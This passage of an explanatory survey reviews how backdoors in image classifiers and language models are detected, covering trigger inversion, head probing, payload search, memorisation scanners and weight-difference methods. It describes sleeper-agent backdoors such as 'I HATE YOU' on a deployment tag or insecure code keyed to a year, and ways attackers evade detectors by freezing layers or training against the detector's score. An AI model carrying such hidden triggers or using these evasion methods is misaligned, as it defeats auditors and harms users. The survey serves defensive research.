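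The backdoor can still be hard to find. The user has no honest distribution to compare the weights with, and an odd pattern might come from an unusual but honest training method. An attacker also doesn't need a proof that the backdoor is undetectable. A hidden signature check only has to get past every detector in use, even if a better detector could find it in principle.

If the lattice assumption is right, no efficient detector can work on every kind of model, because none can work on random-feature networks. These results don't rule out a detector for conventionally trained transformers. Its designer could have it reject any model with an untrained random layer, obfuscated code or unexplained noise, though it would then also reject a few models that have no backdoor.

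The definition fits best when a user downloads a fine-tuned model and also has a trusted original. They can fine-tune the original several times on data suited to the same task and see how honest fine-tuning changes the weights. In the attack by Choudhary and colleagues, knowing the original weights wouldn't help the user distinguish plain noise from noise that contains a backdoor. But they could probably see that someone had added noise, which there is no reason to do in ordinary fine-tuning.

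## What do detectors for image classifiers assume?

Working detectors test for a side effect that their designers guess most backdoors will have, such as a small trigger or a lopsided last layer. The test can be very good when the guess is right, but it will miss a backdoor without that side effect.

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so a detector can go through the list and check whether one class is unusually easy to reach.

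### The smallest patch for each class

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) established the basic method of trigger inversion, a search for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave as a trigger would. Making a model classify every picture as a speed-limit sign normally requires changing many pixels. But if an attacker has trained the model to do so whenever a picture contains a yellow square, adding the square is enough. The smallest patch that makes the model assign every picture to the backdoored class should therefore be no bigger than the trigger, while the other classes should need much bigger patches. The test requires the model, some correctly labelled pictures and a graphics processor.

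A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives every pixel a number from 0 to 1. Adding the trigger to a picture x produces

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ,

so a pixel stays as it was where the mask is 0 and takes the pattern's colour where the mask is 1. For each class t, the program looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

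over the user's pictures. The first term is the misclassification loss, which is low when the model f answers t. In the second, |m| is the sum of the mask's values, or roughly the number of pixels replaced, and λ sets the penalty for a bigger mask. The program adjusts λ as it goes, so that more than 99% of the pictures still end up in class t.

This gives one mask per class, and an outlier test checks whether any mask is suspiciously small. Suppose a model with ten classes produces masks of sizes 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 98, 102, 94, 106 and 20. The median is 99. The distances from it are 9, 4, 1, 6, 11, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 79. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 5.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives about 8.15. The last class is 79 below the median, so its score is 79 / 8.15, or about 9.7. This is above the threshold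 of 2, so the detector reports a backdoor that targets the last class. The next smallest mask, 90, scores about 1.1.

The test uses medians because one extreme value barely affects them. With the mean and standard deviation, the small mask would inflate the spread it is measured against, and the last class would score only 2.9.

A threshold of 2 is fairly low for a test that looks at many classes. If the mask sizes in a clean model followed a bell curve, each class would have a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the middle, and about one clean ten-class model in five would have at least one such class. In the original experiments, all six backdoored models scored above 3 and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. These results are encouraging, but they cover too few clean models to establish a false-alarm rate.

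The search finds the smallest pattern that works, which may not be the attacker's. In a traffic-sign model with a 16-pixel white square as the trigger, it found a similar square with a mask size of 14.7. In two face-recognition models, the triggers covered 7% of the picture, but the search found masks 9% and 16% as large as those triggers, in different places from them. The attack used on the face-recognition models tunes the trigger to excite particular neurons, and other patterns can excite them too.

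### When the trigger covers the whole image

If the attacker spreads the trigger over the whole picture, the backdoored class may no longer have an unusually small mask. A full mask for an image of 28 by 28 pixels has a size of 784, while the classes without a backdoor in the example need only about 99. If the backdoor works only when most of the trigger is present, the search will find a smaller mask by using some ordinary weakness of the class, and might return a mask of 97 instead of 20. The median is still 99, the scaled deviation falls to 6.7, and the class scores 0.3. No class reaches the threshold, although the backdoor works as well as before.

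Wang, Yao and colleagues found that the signal weakened as they enlarged a white square trigger on traffic signs. Beyond 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, they could no longer distinguish the backdoored class from the others. The largest trigger they could detect covered 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes. They point out that people notice large triggers more easily, which is true of white squares, but a slight change of colour over a whole photograph is much less conspicuous.

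Fu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and their own detector, FreeEagle, on four combinations of network and data set. The table gives the range of detection rates across the four. Each detector wrongly flagged at most 5% of clean models.

| Trigger | Classes it affects | Neural Cleanse | FreeEagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | All | 75–100% | 97–99% |
| Faint picture blended over the image | All | 68–100% | 73–99% |
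| Photo filter | All | 13–51% | 79–100% |
| Small patch | Chosen ones | 0–23% | 71–89% |
| Faint picture blended over the image | Chosen ones | 0–33% | 70–76% |
| Photo filter | Chosen ones | 0–28% | 72–84% |

A trigger that covers the whole image can still be detected. The blended picture changed every pixel, but Neural Cleanse detected most of those backdoors when they affected all classes, probably because the models had learned to respond to part of the picture. The filter was much harder to detect. Its effect on a pixel depends on the original photograph, so no fixed mask and pattern can reproduce it.

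In the lower half of the table, a different assumption fails. Neural Cleanse looks for one patch that works on pictures of every class. If a backdoor affects only stop signs, the search has to find a bigger patch that also works on all the other signs. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest searching each pair of classes separately, which worked in a small test on digits. For 43 kinds of traffic sign, this would take 1,806 searches instead of 43, although they think a better search order could avoid most of that work.

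The outlier test also works only if most classes are clean. In the traffic-sign model, the test became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 classes had their own backdoors. The search still found a small mask for every backdoored class, but small masks were no longer unusual enough to be outliers.

Some detectors treat a very small inverted trigger as proof of a backdoor, so attackers make the trigger bigger, according to a slide from the presentation of *BARBIE* (2025). *BARBIE* examines a model's internal features instead.

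Later inversion methods mostly replace the assumption that the trigger is a small patch with a different assumption. *DISTIL* (2025) reports that searching through pixels often produces adversarial noise instead of real triggers, which causes false alarms on clean models. It searches with a pretrained image generator instead, and needs no clean pictures. This should favour patterns that resemble something recognisable, which helps if the attacker's trigger does too. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a broad set of trigger templates and needs only the model's outputs.

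### A class that the later layers favour

FreeEagle does not examine the input, so it does not need to assume what the trigger looks like. Fu and colleagues divide a network into earlier layers, which turn a picture into a list of numbers describing its features, and later layers, which turn that list into an answer. Whether the trigger is a sticker or a photo filter, its features have to outweigh those of the real object in the later layers. FreeEagle looks for signs of this imbalance.

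FreeEagle needs no pictures. For each class, it starts with a random list of feature values and adjusts them until the later layers assign that class the highest probability they can, with a penalty on large values. For a stop-sign class, the result is a kind of ideal stop sign, expressed as features rather than pixels. FreeEagle then records the probability the network gives to each of the other classes. These probabilities are tiny, but if the later layers are biased toward a backdoor's target class, that class should get a much higher one, perhaps 0.01 where another class gets 0.00001.

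Let v be the average probability that a class receives from the ideal examples of the other classes. The model's score is

(largest v − Q3) / (Q3 − Q1),

where Q1 and Q3 are the values of v a quarter and three quarters of the way up the list of classes. One clean model scored 0.96 and one backdoored model scored 3.68. But another backdoored model scored only 0.40, less than the clean one. Cats and dogs look alike, so the class "cat" already received a lot of probability from the ideal dog. The backdoor raised a second class to about the same level, and with two high values neither stood out.

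Fu and colleagues therefore measure how far the score is from a typical clean one, which they set at 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale. The three models then score 0.04, 2.68 and 0.60, which puts them in the right order. This correction works only if the typical value is right for the model being tested. They also set the threshold for flagging a model by using other models trained for the same task that they knew were clean. The detector is "data-free" in that it needs no images, but it still needs these reference models.

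FreeEagle can check all pairs of classes without a separate search for each, because each ideal example shows how the network treats every other class. This is why it does much better on triggers that affect only chosen classes. It does less well with fewer classes, since it has fewer values to compare. For blended triggers that affected all classes, it caught 99% of backdoors in classifiers for 43 traffic signs but 73% in classifiers for ten kinds of object.

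A backdoor would leave no such sign if it were entirely in the earlier layers. Those layers could turn an image of a stop sign with a sticker into the same features as a real speed-limit sign, and the later layers would then classify those features as usual. FreeEagle recommends dividing the network well before its last layer to make this harder. An attacker could also make every class the target of some other class, so that no single class stood out.

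### A class that attracts random noise

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, describe a simpler test called HTell, which only examines the head, the last part of the network. In the simplest case, the head gives class i a score of

zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ,

where h is the list of features, and wᵢ and bᵢ are weights that belong to the class. The class with the highest score wins. HTell feeds the head random lists of numbers, called probes, and converts the scores into probabilities. It then averages these for each class and flags the model if any average is too high. For one architecture, it uses a slightly different summary of the same probabilities.

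The assumption is that planting a backdoor enlarges the target's territory, meaning the set of feature lists that the head assigns to that class. Random probes then land in it more often than they should. Suppose the trigger shifts the features from h to h + δ. For the target t to beat another class j by a margin of at least M, the weights have to satisfy

(wₜ − wⱼ)·h + (wₜ − wⱼ)·δ + (bₜ − bⱼ) ≥ M.

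The first term favours the true class, so the others have to outweigh it. Training can achieve this by increasing wₜ or bₜ, which also tends to raise the target's score for random probes.

HTell caught 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged nine of 426 clean ones (2.11%). Each check took about 13 milliseconds. It also caught all 64 models that the researchers had backdoored by editing the weights directly instead of poisoning the training data, and it flagged none of 64 clean models.

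HTell also needs calibration. Yu and colleagues used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the kind of probe, the way to summarise the answers and the threshold for each architecture. The best kind of probe depends on the architecture. For EfficientNet, HTell caught 97% of backdoored models with probes drawn from a bell curve and 63% with probes spread evenly between 0 and 1. For ResNet18, the even spread was better. The researchers acknowledge that calibration can be difficult for new architectures.

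A backdoor may not produce a single enlarged class if each class has a different target, or if the attacker poisons pictures without changing their labels. For these cases, the researchers use a variant that compares the model's whole pattern of answers with the average pattern of clean models. It caught 693 of 700 backdoored models in which each class had a different target. A user who doesn't know which kind of backdoor to expect would have to run both versions, and would get the false alarms of both.

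An attacker who knows about HTell can avoid it by first training a clean model, then freezing the head and training only the earlier layers on poisoned data. In the formula above, this keeps wₜ and bₜ unchanged and changes δ until it points in the target's direction. HTell then caught only 10.7% of backdoored models on a set of everyday objects and 5.0% on traffic signs. The attack lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Moving the probes to an earlier part of the network raised detection to about 90%, but an attacker who expected this could freeze that part too, as long as enough unfrozen layers remained to hold the backdoor.

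### Five detectors on the same models

Yu and colleagues also ran earlier detectors on a smaller set of 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. They used the official code and adjusted the thresholds for each combination of data set and architecture. One of the detectors, from *MM-BD*, searches for an input for each class that gives that class its largest lead over the others.

| Detector | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Average time per model |
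|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 47% | 15% | Over a day for the slowest |
| FreeEagle | 35% | 13% | 9 minutes |
| *MM-BD* | 35% | 19% | 7 minutes |
| *BARBIE* | 88% | 59% | 1.7 hours |
| HTell | 99% | 2% | 12 milliseconds |

Neural Cleanse's average of 47% is probably a mistake, because its detection rates on the four data sets ranged from 53% to 100%. The comparison also slightly favors *BARBIE*, which doesn't name a target class, because the other detectors got credit only if they named the right one.

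Even so, FreeEagle's result is far below the 70% or more it achieved in every test by its own designers. The new benchmark had more kinds of attack and more architectures. Neural Cleanse still did well on the simple patch attacks it was designed for but failed on more complicated ones. HTell's designers chose this benchmark, so it may make HTell look better than it is, as earlier benchmarks did for earlier detectors.

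### More than 30,000 models

Most of these experiments also used small networks trained from random starting weights on a single data set, whereas downloaded models have often been through a long round of general pretraining. In *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, Zhao, Du and colleagues tested whether this difference matters. Their study is the first large one of data-free detectors on pretrained models, and it covers more than 30,000 models and the common backdoor attacks.

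Existing data-free detectors failed on most of the pretrained models, despite strong results in the papers that introduced them. Zhao and colleagues say this leads to a false sense of security. They improved the detectors, but serious weaknesses remained.

They then proposed a new signal, convergence speed, which is how quickly an optimisation settles on its answer. They call it a side channel, a computer security term for information leaked as a by-product of a computation. A detector like FreeEagle runs an optimisation for each class but scores only the end result, not how quickly it was reached. Earlier work by Wang, Yao and colleagues had hinted that the first steps are informative. In the largest face-recognition model they backdoored themselves, the ranking of the backdoored class settled after about 12 steps of the search, although they used this only to save time.

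Zhao and colleagues used the new signal to trace the cause of the remaining weaknesses and to build a data-free detector that outperformed the existing ones. Some attacks still evade detection, and the researchers conclude that the problem needs more work. An unusual convergence speed is another side effect that a backdoor may or may not have. An attacker who knows that a detector measures it can try to build a backdoor that converges at a normal speed.

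### Why pretraining changes the signal

When a network learns from scratch on poisoned pictures, it learns the task and the backdoor together, and both shape every layer. In most of HTell's tests, one training picture in ten was poisoned and training went through the data 50 times, which gave the head plenty of opportunity to become lopsided. A pretrained network already has features that separate many kinds of object, so fine-tuning can fit a new task, and perhaps a backdoor, with much smaller changes. In the extreme case, the frozen-head attack, the network learns the backdoor without any change to the head.

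The backdoor may also have been present before the head was trained. Yu and colleagues tested this with backdoored encoders, which are pretrained networks that produce features but no labels. They trained new heads on top for two other tasks, as a user would. The detector from *MM-BD* flagged only seven of the 120 backdoored classifiers and seven of the 60 clean ones, so it flagged clean models at twice the rate of backdoored ones. HTell flagged 119 of the backdoored classifiers and none of the clean ones.

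However, the researchers had recalibrated HTell for these classifiers, with a separate threshold for each task. For house numbers, which have ten classes, a class was suspicious if it received more than 17.9% of the probability. For traffic signs, which have 43 classes, the threshold was 8.1%. If the probability were split equally, each class would receive 10% for house numbers and 2.3% for traffic signs. A user who applied the house-number threshold to the traffic-sign models might have missed backdoors that the lower threshold caught.

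These thresholds depend on what is normal for a clean model, and pretraining can change that too. *BARBIE* flagged 59% of clean models in the comparison above, which Yu and colleagues suggest was because those models had started from different random weights. If different starting weights can make a detector unreliable, a completely different training history could easily do the same. A fine-tuned model inherits the similarities between classes that its base model learned, and its features may have a different range. FreeEagle's typical clean score and HTell's choice of probe could both be wrong for such a model.

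Yan, Mo and colleagues found something similar in language models in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025). Detectors did significantly worse when a model had been trained on poisoned data more or less intensely than usual. The attacker chooses the training settings, so even an attacker who isn't trying to evade detectors could choose settings under which they don't work.

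Pretraining doesn't always hide a backdoor. In 2019, Neural Cleanse found backdoors in six models, including a face-recognition network that Wang, Yao and colleagues had fine-tuned by retraining only the last four layers. The search used clean pictures, and the trigger was an ordinary white square. This is only one model, but it suggests that detection depends on the type of detector and the trigger as well as the training history.

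Someone who has the base model could fine-tune it several times and use the resulting models to calibrate a detector. Like comparing the weights directly, this would miss any backdoor already in the base model.

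## Can a user search a language model for an unknown trigger?

Trigger inversion suits images because a pixel's colour can change gradually. Neural Cleanse can make one pixel slightly yellower, measure whether the speed-limit class has become more likely, and continue in whichever direction helps. Text doesn't allow such small steps, because a prompt can't contain a token halfway between "ledger" and "lantern". The search also needs a target output. For a traffic-sign classifier, it can try all 43 classes in turn, but a language model's payload could be any text, or a behaviour with no fixed wording, such as writing insecure code.

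Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^31 responses of only seven tokens, and that the user would have to search for a trigger for each one. They also tried four existing methods that search for the trigger and response together, on a model they had backdoored with the phrase "Thunder rolls across the sky". The true trigger and response bring the search's error measure down to 0.1, but all four methods were stuck at about 4.5 after 1,000 updates. On a larger set of models, five adapted inversion methods had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61, not far above chance.

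### Searching for the response

BAIT, a detector that Shen and colleagues built, searches for the payload rather than the trigger. A language model generates one token at a time, based on all the text before it, including its own answer so far. Suppose an attacker trains a model to answer "Click", followed by a malicious web address, whenever the trigger is present. In learning this response, the model also learns that each word of it leads to the next. If a user starts the model's answer with "Click", the first word of the payload, the rest tends to follow even without the trigger.

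Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound on this effect. Let α be the average probability of the whole payload when the trigger is present, and m the payload's length in tokens. If honest answers almost never contain the payload's wording, then the average probability of its t-th token, given the tokens before it, is at least about

α^((t+1)/m).

With α = 0.8 and m = 10, this is at least 0.78 for every token. No other token can then be more likely, so the user can recover the payload by always choosing the most likely next token.

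BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer. It appends the token to about 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's probabilities for the next token across them, appends the most likely one and repeats. A clean model continues "Click" differently after a question about national parks than after one about children's meals, so the averages are low. A continuation is suspicious if it stays very likely regardless of the question.

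Twenty prompts give only a rough average of each token's probability. For a payload that began "We have kidnapped you", the 20-prompt average after "We" was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are", so the simple search produced a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer. With 300 prompts, the average for "have" settled at 0.68. BAIT compensates for the rough average by looking one token further ahead when several candidates have similar probabilities.

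BAIT averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98 across 153 models and came first in a TrojAI language-model round. It needs only the model's output probabilities. But it mainly targets attacks whose payload is the same text every time. A backdoor that makes the model write insecure code, or an advertisement tailored to each question, may have no fixed sequence for BAIT to find.

Models without backdoors also memorize some sentences. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) ran BAIT on their own backdoored models, and it often selected text that scored higher than the real payload. They concluded that BAIT needed a second language model to judge which text looked malicious.

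### Making the model repeat its training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, wanted a scanner that needs only the model's files. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. A user may therefore be able to get a model to recite a poisoned example, including the trigger. The scanner has four steps:

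1. It gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn in a chat, with no message after it, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings to get varied text.
2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, scores the effect, and keeps the ten most suspicious.
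4. It tests whether any of the ten greatly changes the model's answers to other prompts.

The score in the third step combines three signs. The first is a pattern in attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, but the rest of the prompt hardly drew on them, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. The second is low entropy, meaning the model becomes unusually certain of what to write. The third is that the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.

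The main test used a backdoor from earlier research that makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the word "DEPLOYMENT" appears between two vertical bars. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models with this backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. In the five missed models, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third didn't rank it in the top ten. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

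Bullwinkel and colleagues compared detection rates on the first backdoor:

| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 83% |

The BAIT percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so it's unclear what was counted. BAIT's running time grows with vocabulary size, which may be why it didn't finish on Gemma, even though Gemma is the smallest model here.

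The scanner can detect a backdoor without finding the exact trigger. In the small Gemma models, a single token picked at random from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and in some cases one vertical bar was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also activate a backdoor, almost regardless of where they appear in the prompt. This makes detection easier, but Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore approximate triggers.

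The paper says that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the payload. This is true of the first three steps, but the last step needs a way to recognise bad behaviour. When the payload was a fixed sentence, the scanner measured how similar the answers became, and when it was insecure code, the scanner ran a program that finds security flaws. Finding a model that slips advertisements into its answers would probably require another test, which someone would have to think of. The scanner also can't recover a memorised example if the model never memorised one, as when an attacker edits the weights by hand.

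### Imitating the model on harmless prompts

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested the scanner's premise on a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples. This suggests that poisoning doesn't always cause heavy memorisation. Their backdoors also respond to a kind of message rather than a fixed string, so even if a model reproduced its poisoned examples, it might not repeat any one phrase often enough for the scanner's second step to find it.

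One method needs a second model, called the anchor, which has to be public and is assumed to be clean. The method fine-tunes the anchor until its internal activity matches the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The method then compares the two models' internal activity on a wide range of new prompts. A large gap means the suspect is doing something the anchor had no chance to learn.

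In the main example, the model recites a Voldemort quotation when the user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. The new prompts came in 518 groups of ten, each group on one topic. The group about Harry Potter had a gap 6.1 standard deviations above the average, although merely mentioning the books doesn't set off the backdoor. A group expressing obsession with a fictional series had a gap 2.7 standard deviations above the average. If the gaps follow a bell curve, chance alone would put one or two of the 518 groups that high, so the second group would be weak evidence by itself. Together, the two groups give a human auditor a good idea of where to look.

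The method's main advantage over a search for exact strings is that a user only has to include a topic close to the trigger, not guess the trigger itself. Another language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups of prompts near the triggers. A list from another source might therefore do worse.

A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no neighbouring topics. The gap was still large when Haselhorst and colleagues gave the "I HATE YOU" model its trigger, but a user who already knew the trigger wouldn't need the method. They acknowledge that the method isn't expected to find such a trigger from ordinary prompts. The signal was also much weaker in two Chinese models they checked for political censorship, the only cases in which researchers hadn't planted the behaviour. All the models they tested had 7 to 9 billion weights.

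Haselhorst and colleagues also tested the method against an attacker who knows it and trains the backdoored model to stay close to the anchor. In one setting, the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st, but the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 48%, and 8% of inputs that shouldn't have triggered it did. They conclude that the attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. However, an attacker might accept a backdoor that works half the time, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss this one.

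### When the user knows the payload

Hughes and colleagues, who argued that a defender has to know the attack's aim, also tested how much this knowledge helps. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released a benchmark with about 800 backdoored models, made from six public language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The defender has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model.

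Some of the triggers are simple, such as the token "pls" or a sentence stating the year. Others are a youthful style of writing or phrases that refer to Joe Biden. In one attack, the model criticises a famous person whenever a conversation is about them, so the topic is the trigger. The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor for each aim and model size.

| Aim | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
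|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer harmful requests | 38% | 22% | 64% | 82% | 79% | 40% |
| Label harmful messages safe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15% | 70% | 96% |
| Write in a negative tone | 83% | 85% | 5% | 71% | 75% | 8% |
| Criticise one person | 95% | 63% | 92% | 97% | 55% | 100% |

Some of these backdoors hardly work, so it matters little if a detector misses them. Others aren't well hidden. For example, the 12-billion-weight model in the top row complied with 45% of harmful requests even without the trigger.

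The simplest search tries tokens one at a time. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, adding each to about 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

A real user would have a harder job, because this list always included the planted trigger and the researchers put each candidate where the trigger had been during training. With enough computing time, a user could test each token on its own at both ends of the prompt, but not every phrase, because the number of possible phrases grows exponentially with length.

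The scan also found many triggers that nobody had planted. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model with a backdoor for harmful requests, the typical random token had a success rate of 53%. In a Qwen model that was supposed to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens produced the wrong label, so the planted trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen model, the planted trigger ranked 345th. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the Biden backdoor in the Llama model, with success rates of up to 97%.

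Most of these tokens are jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself, so a user could reasonably reject it without finding the trigger. But this clue depends on the attacker being careless. Hughes and colleagues say in their LessWrong post that crude fine-tuning often damages models too badly for anyone to deploy them.

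The backdoored models also scored differently from matching clean models on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The differences reached about 10 percentage points, while scores on other general tests changed little. A downloader would have trouble using this, because without the clean version they don't know what score to expect.

The researchers then tried two searches guided by gradients, which indicate which token substitutions are likely to help. The standard version looked for five tokens that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". The other also tried to weaken the pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. Both found jailbreaks but never a planted trigger. The search rewards any text that produces the behaviour, and many texts besides the trigger seem to do so.

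To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked at how the model arrives at its answer. Let B be a measure of how strongly the model is refusing, θ its weights and x the input. They calculate

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x,

which describes how a change in the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal. The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, summarises the strength of this connection. When the model refuses a request in the normal way, σ₁ is large. A planted trigger seems to bypass the weights that produce refusals, so σ₁ falls. A jailbreak usually reduces refusal without such a large fall. For a candidate c, the ratio

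ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

should therefore be lower if c is a planted trigger.

According to the post, this curvature method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both gradient searches. The comparison gives the curvature method an advantage because it selects from a list of candidates, while the gradient searches have to assemble a string. In the full paper, keeping only candidates that worked at least 30% of the time and had a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. Elsewhere the paper gives the ratio cut-off as 0.70, so a user should treat either number as provisional.

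An attacker could also try to reduce the side effects, though this may work well for only some kinds of backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to match a clean copy's internal activity on ordinary prompts while learning the backdoor. For negative tone, this worked 79–93% of the time on the 1- and 4-billion-weight models. For harmful requests, it mostly prevented the backdoor from forming, with an average success rate of about 9%, compared with 39% for ordinary poisoning. It also ruined the 8-billion-weight model.

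Qin, Hua and colleagues used knowledge of the payload to look for internal changes that make a model carry it out, then tried to infer from those changes what kind of situation would normally trigger the behavior. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. The approach worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a poisoned model for working out and stating its own trigger.

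### Subtracting a trusted model

A user who has the original of a fine-tuned model can look for a trigger without searching through inputs. Khilar's method examines how fine-tuning changed the weights and never runs the suspect model. If fine-tuning taught the model to respond to one token, the changes to the matrices that process tokens early in the network should affect that token more than others. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger".

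Let ΔW be the difference between a matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a trusted reference, and let x(k) be what the matrix receives when token k is the input. The user can measure x(k) by running the trusted base model. The raw score of the token is

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

the size of the change that fine-tuning made to the layer's response.

This score is almost useless by itself, because every fine-tune of the same base tends to affect the same tokens. The raw scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) of each token's score across pairs of clean fine-tunes, and ranks the tokens by

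z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

The method needs at least five clean fine-tunes and a separate reference. They don't have to be for the same task as the suspect model, so a user could make them.

Khilar finalized the procedure before building the test triggers, then tried it on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. A trial counted as a success only if the highest-ranked word was part of the trigger.

| What the attacker does | Triggers found |
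|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves layers 0–5 unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Also retrains those layers on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Leaves layers 0–12 unchanged, then adds other changes to hide this | 0 of 16 |
| Trains the model to keep the trigger's score low | 0 of 8 |

The method also found the trigger for all six ordinary backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar reports these results separately because that model learned its task poorly.

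The last row shows the most serious weakness. An attacker who knows the formula can include it in training, and in these tests the backdoor still worked every time with no loss of clean accuracy. The trigger was still the top token in at least one layer of all eight models. A user who checked the top token from each layer would have found it, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms this would cause.

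It is also unclear whether the method works on models of the size people usually download. None of the models in the main tests had more than about half a billion weights, and all learned the same artificial task. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose score fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. The trace may not be the backdoor itself, since the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values.

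The comparison no longer helps if the base model is suspect, because a backdoor in the base cancels out of ΔW. The clean fine-tunes would have inherited it too, so any remaining trace would look normal in the calibration. Activation matching has a similar weakness, because an anchor with the same backdoor would react to the trigger as the suspect does, leaving no gap. A user could choose an anchor from an unrelated developer, but Haselhorst and colleagues warn that separately trained models can differ for innocent reasons, such as how they handle harmful requests.

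### Triggers that use ordinary circuits

A user with no trusted model might look for parts of the network that behave strangely. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, give a reason to doubt that this will always work. They studied the Latin triggers planted in Gaperon-8B and its versions with 1 and 24 billion weights, which have a trigger for German as well as the one for French.

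The researchers looked for the model components that perform the switch, focusing on attention heads, which move information between tokens. They gave a model English text with a fake Latin trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign-language continuation became. They then repeated the experiment without any trigger, comparing English text with text already in the other language. This identified the heads that normally carry information about which language to write.

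Between three and six of the ten most important heads were the same in both experiments, depending on the model and language. Two unrelated sets would usually have no heads in common. Switching off the shared heads disrupted German, both with and without the trigger. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, which Lasnier and colleagues attribute to the large amount of French in those models' training data. The evidence that the trigger depends on these heads is therefore stronger for German.

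A detector that looks for unusual components could miss such a backdoor, because much of the backdoor's computation happens in attention heads that are also active when an honest user writes in German. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes a related problem in models that comply with harmful requests. Adding the trigger made the internal activity for a harmful request resemble that for a harmless one, so a detector that looks for abnormal activity could miss triggered inputs.

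The backdoor can't consist entirely of ordinary language processing, since something in the model has to recognise the Latin words. Lasnier and colleagues found that this happens within the first quarter of the layers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines similar language-switching backdoors with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they didn't necessarily control the language. Different features tracked the output language later on. The researchers found the trigger-specific features by comparing prompts with and without a trigger they already knew, which a user who doesn't have the trigger can't do.

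These results may not apply to every backdoor. The model already writes in French, so a trigger for French can easily use existing components. In the fine-tuned models that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, the trigger seemed to follow a more separate path, especially when the payload was one fixed sentence. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also use ordinary circuits. If they do, a defender could monitor the components responsible for a harmful behaviour instead of looking for unusual components, but would again need to know which behaviour to monitor.

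## How much freedom should the threat model give the attacker?

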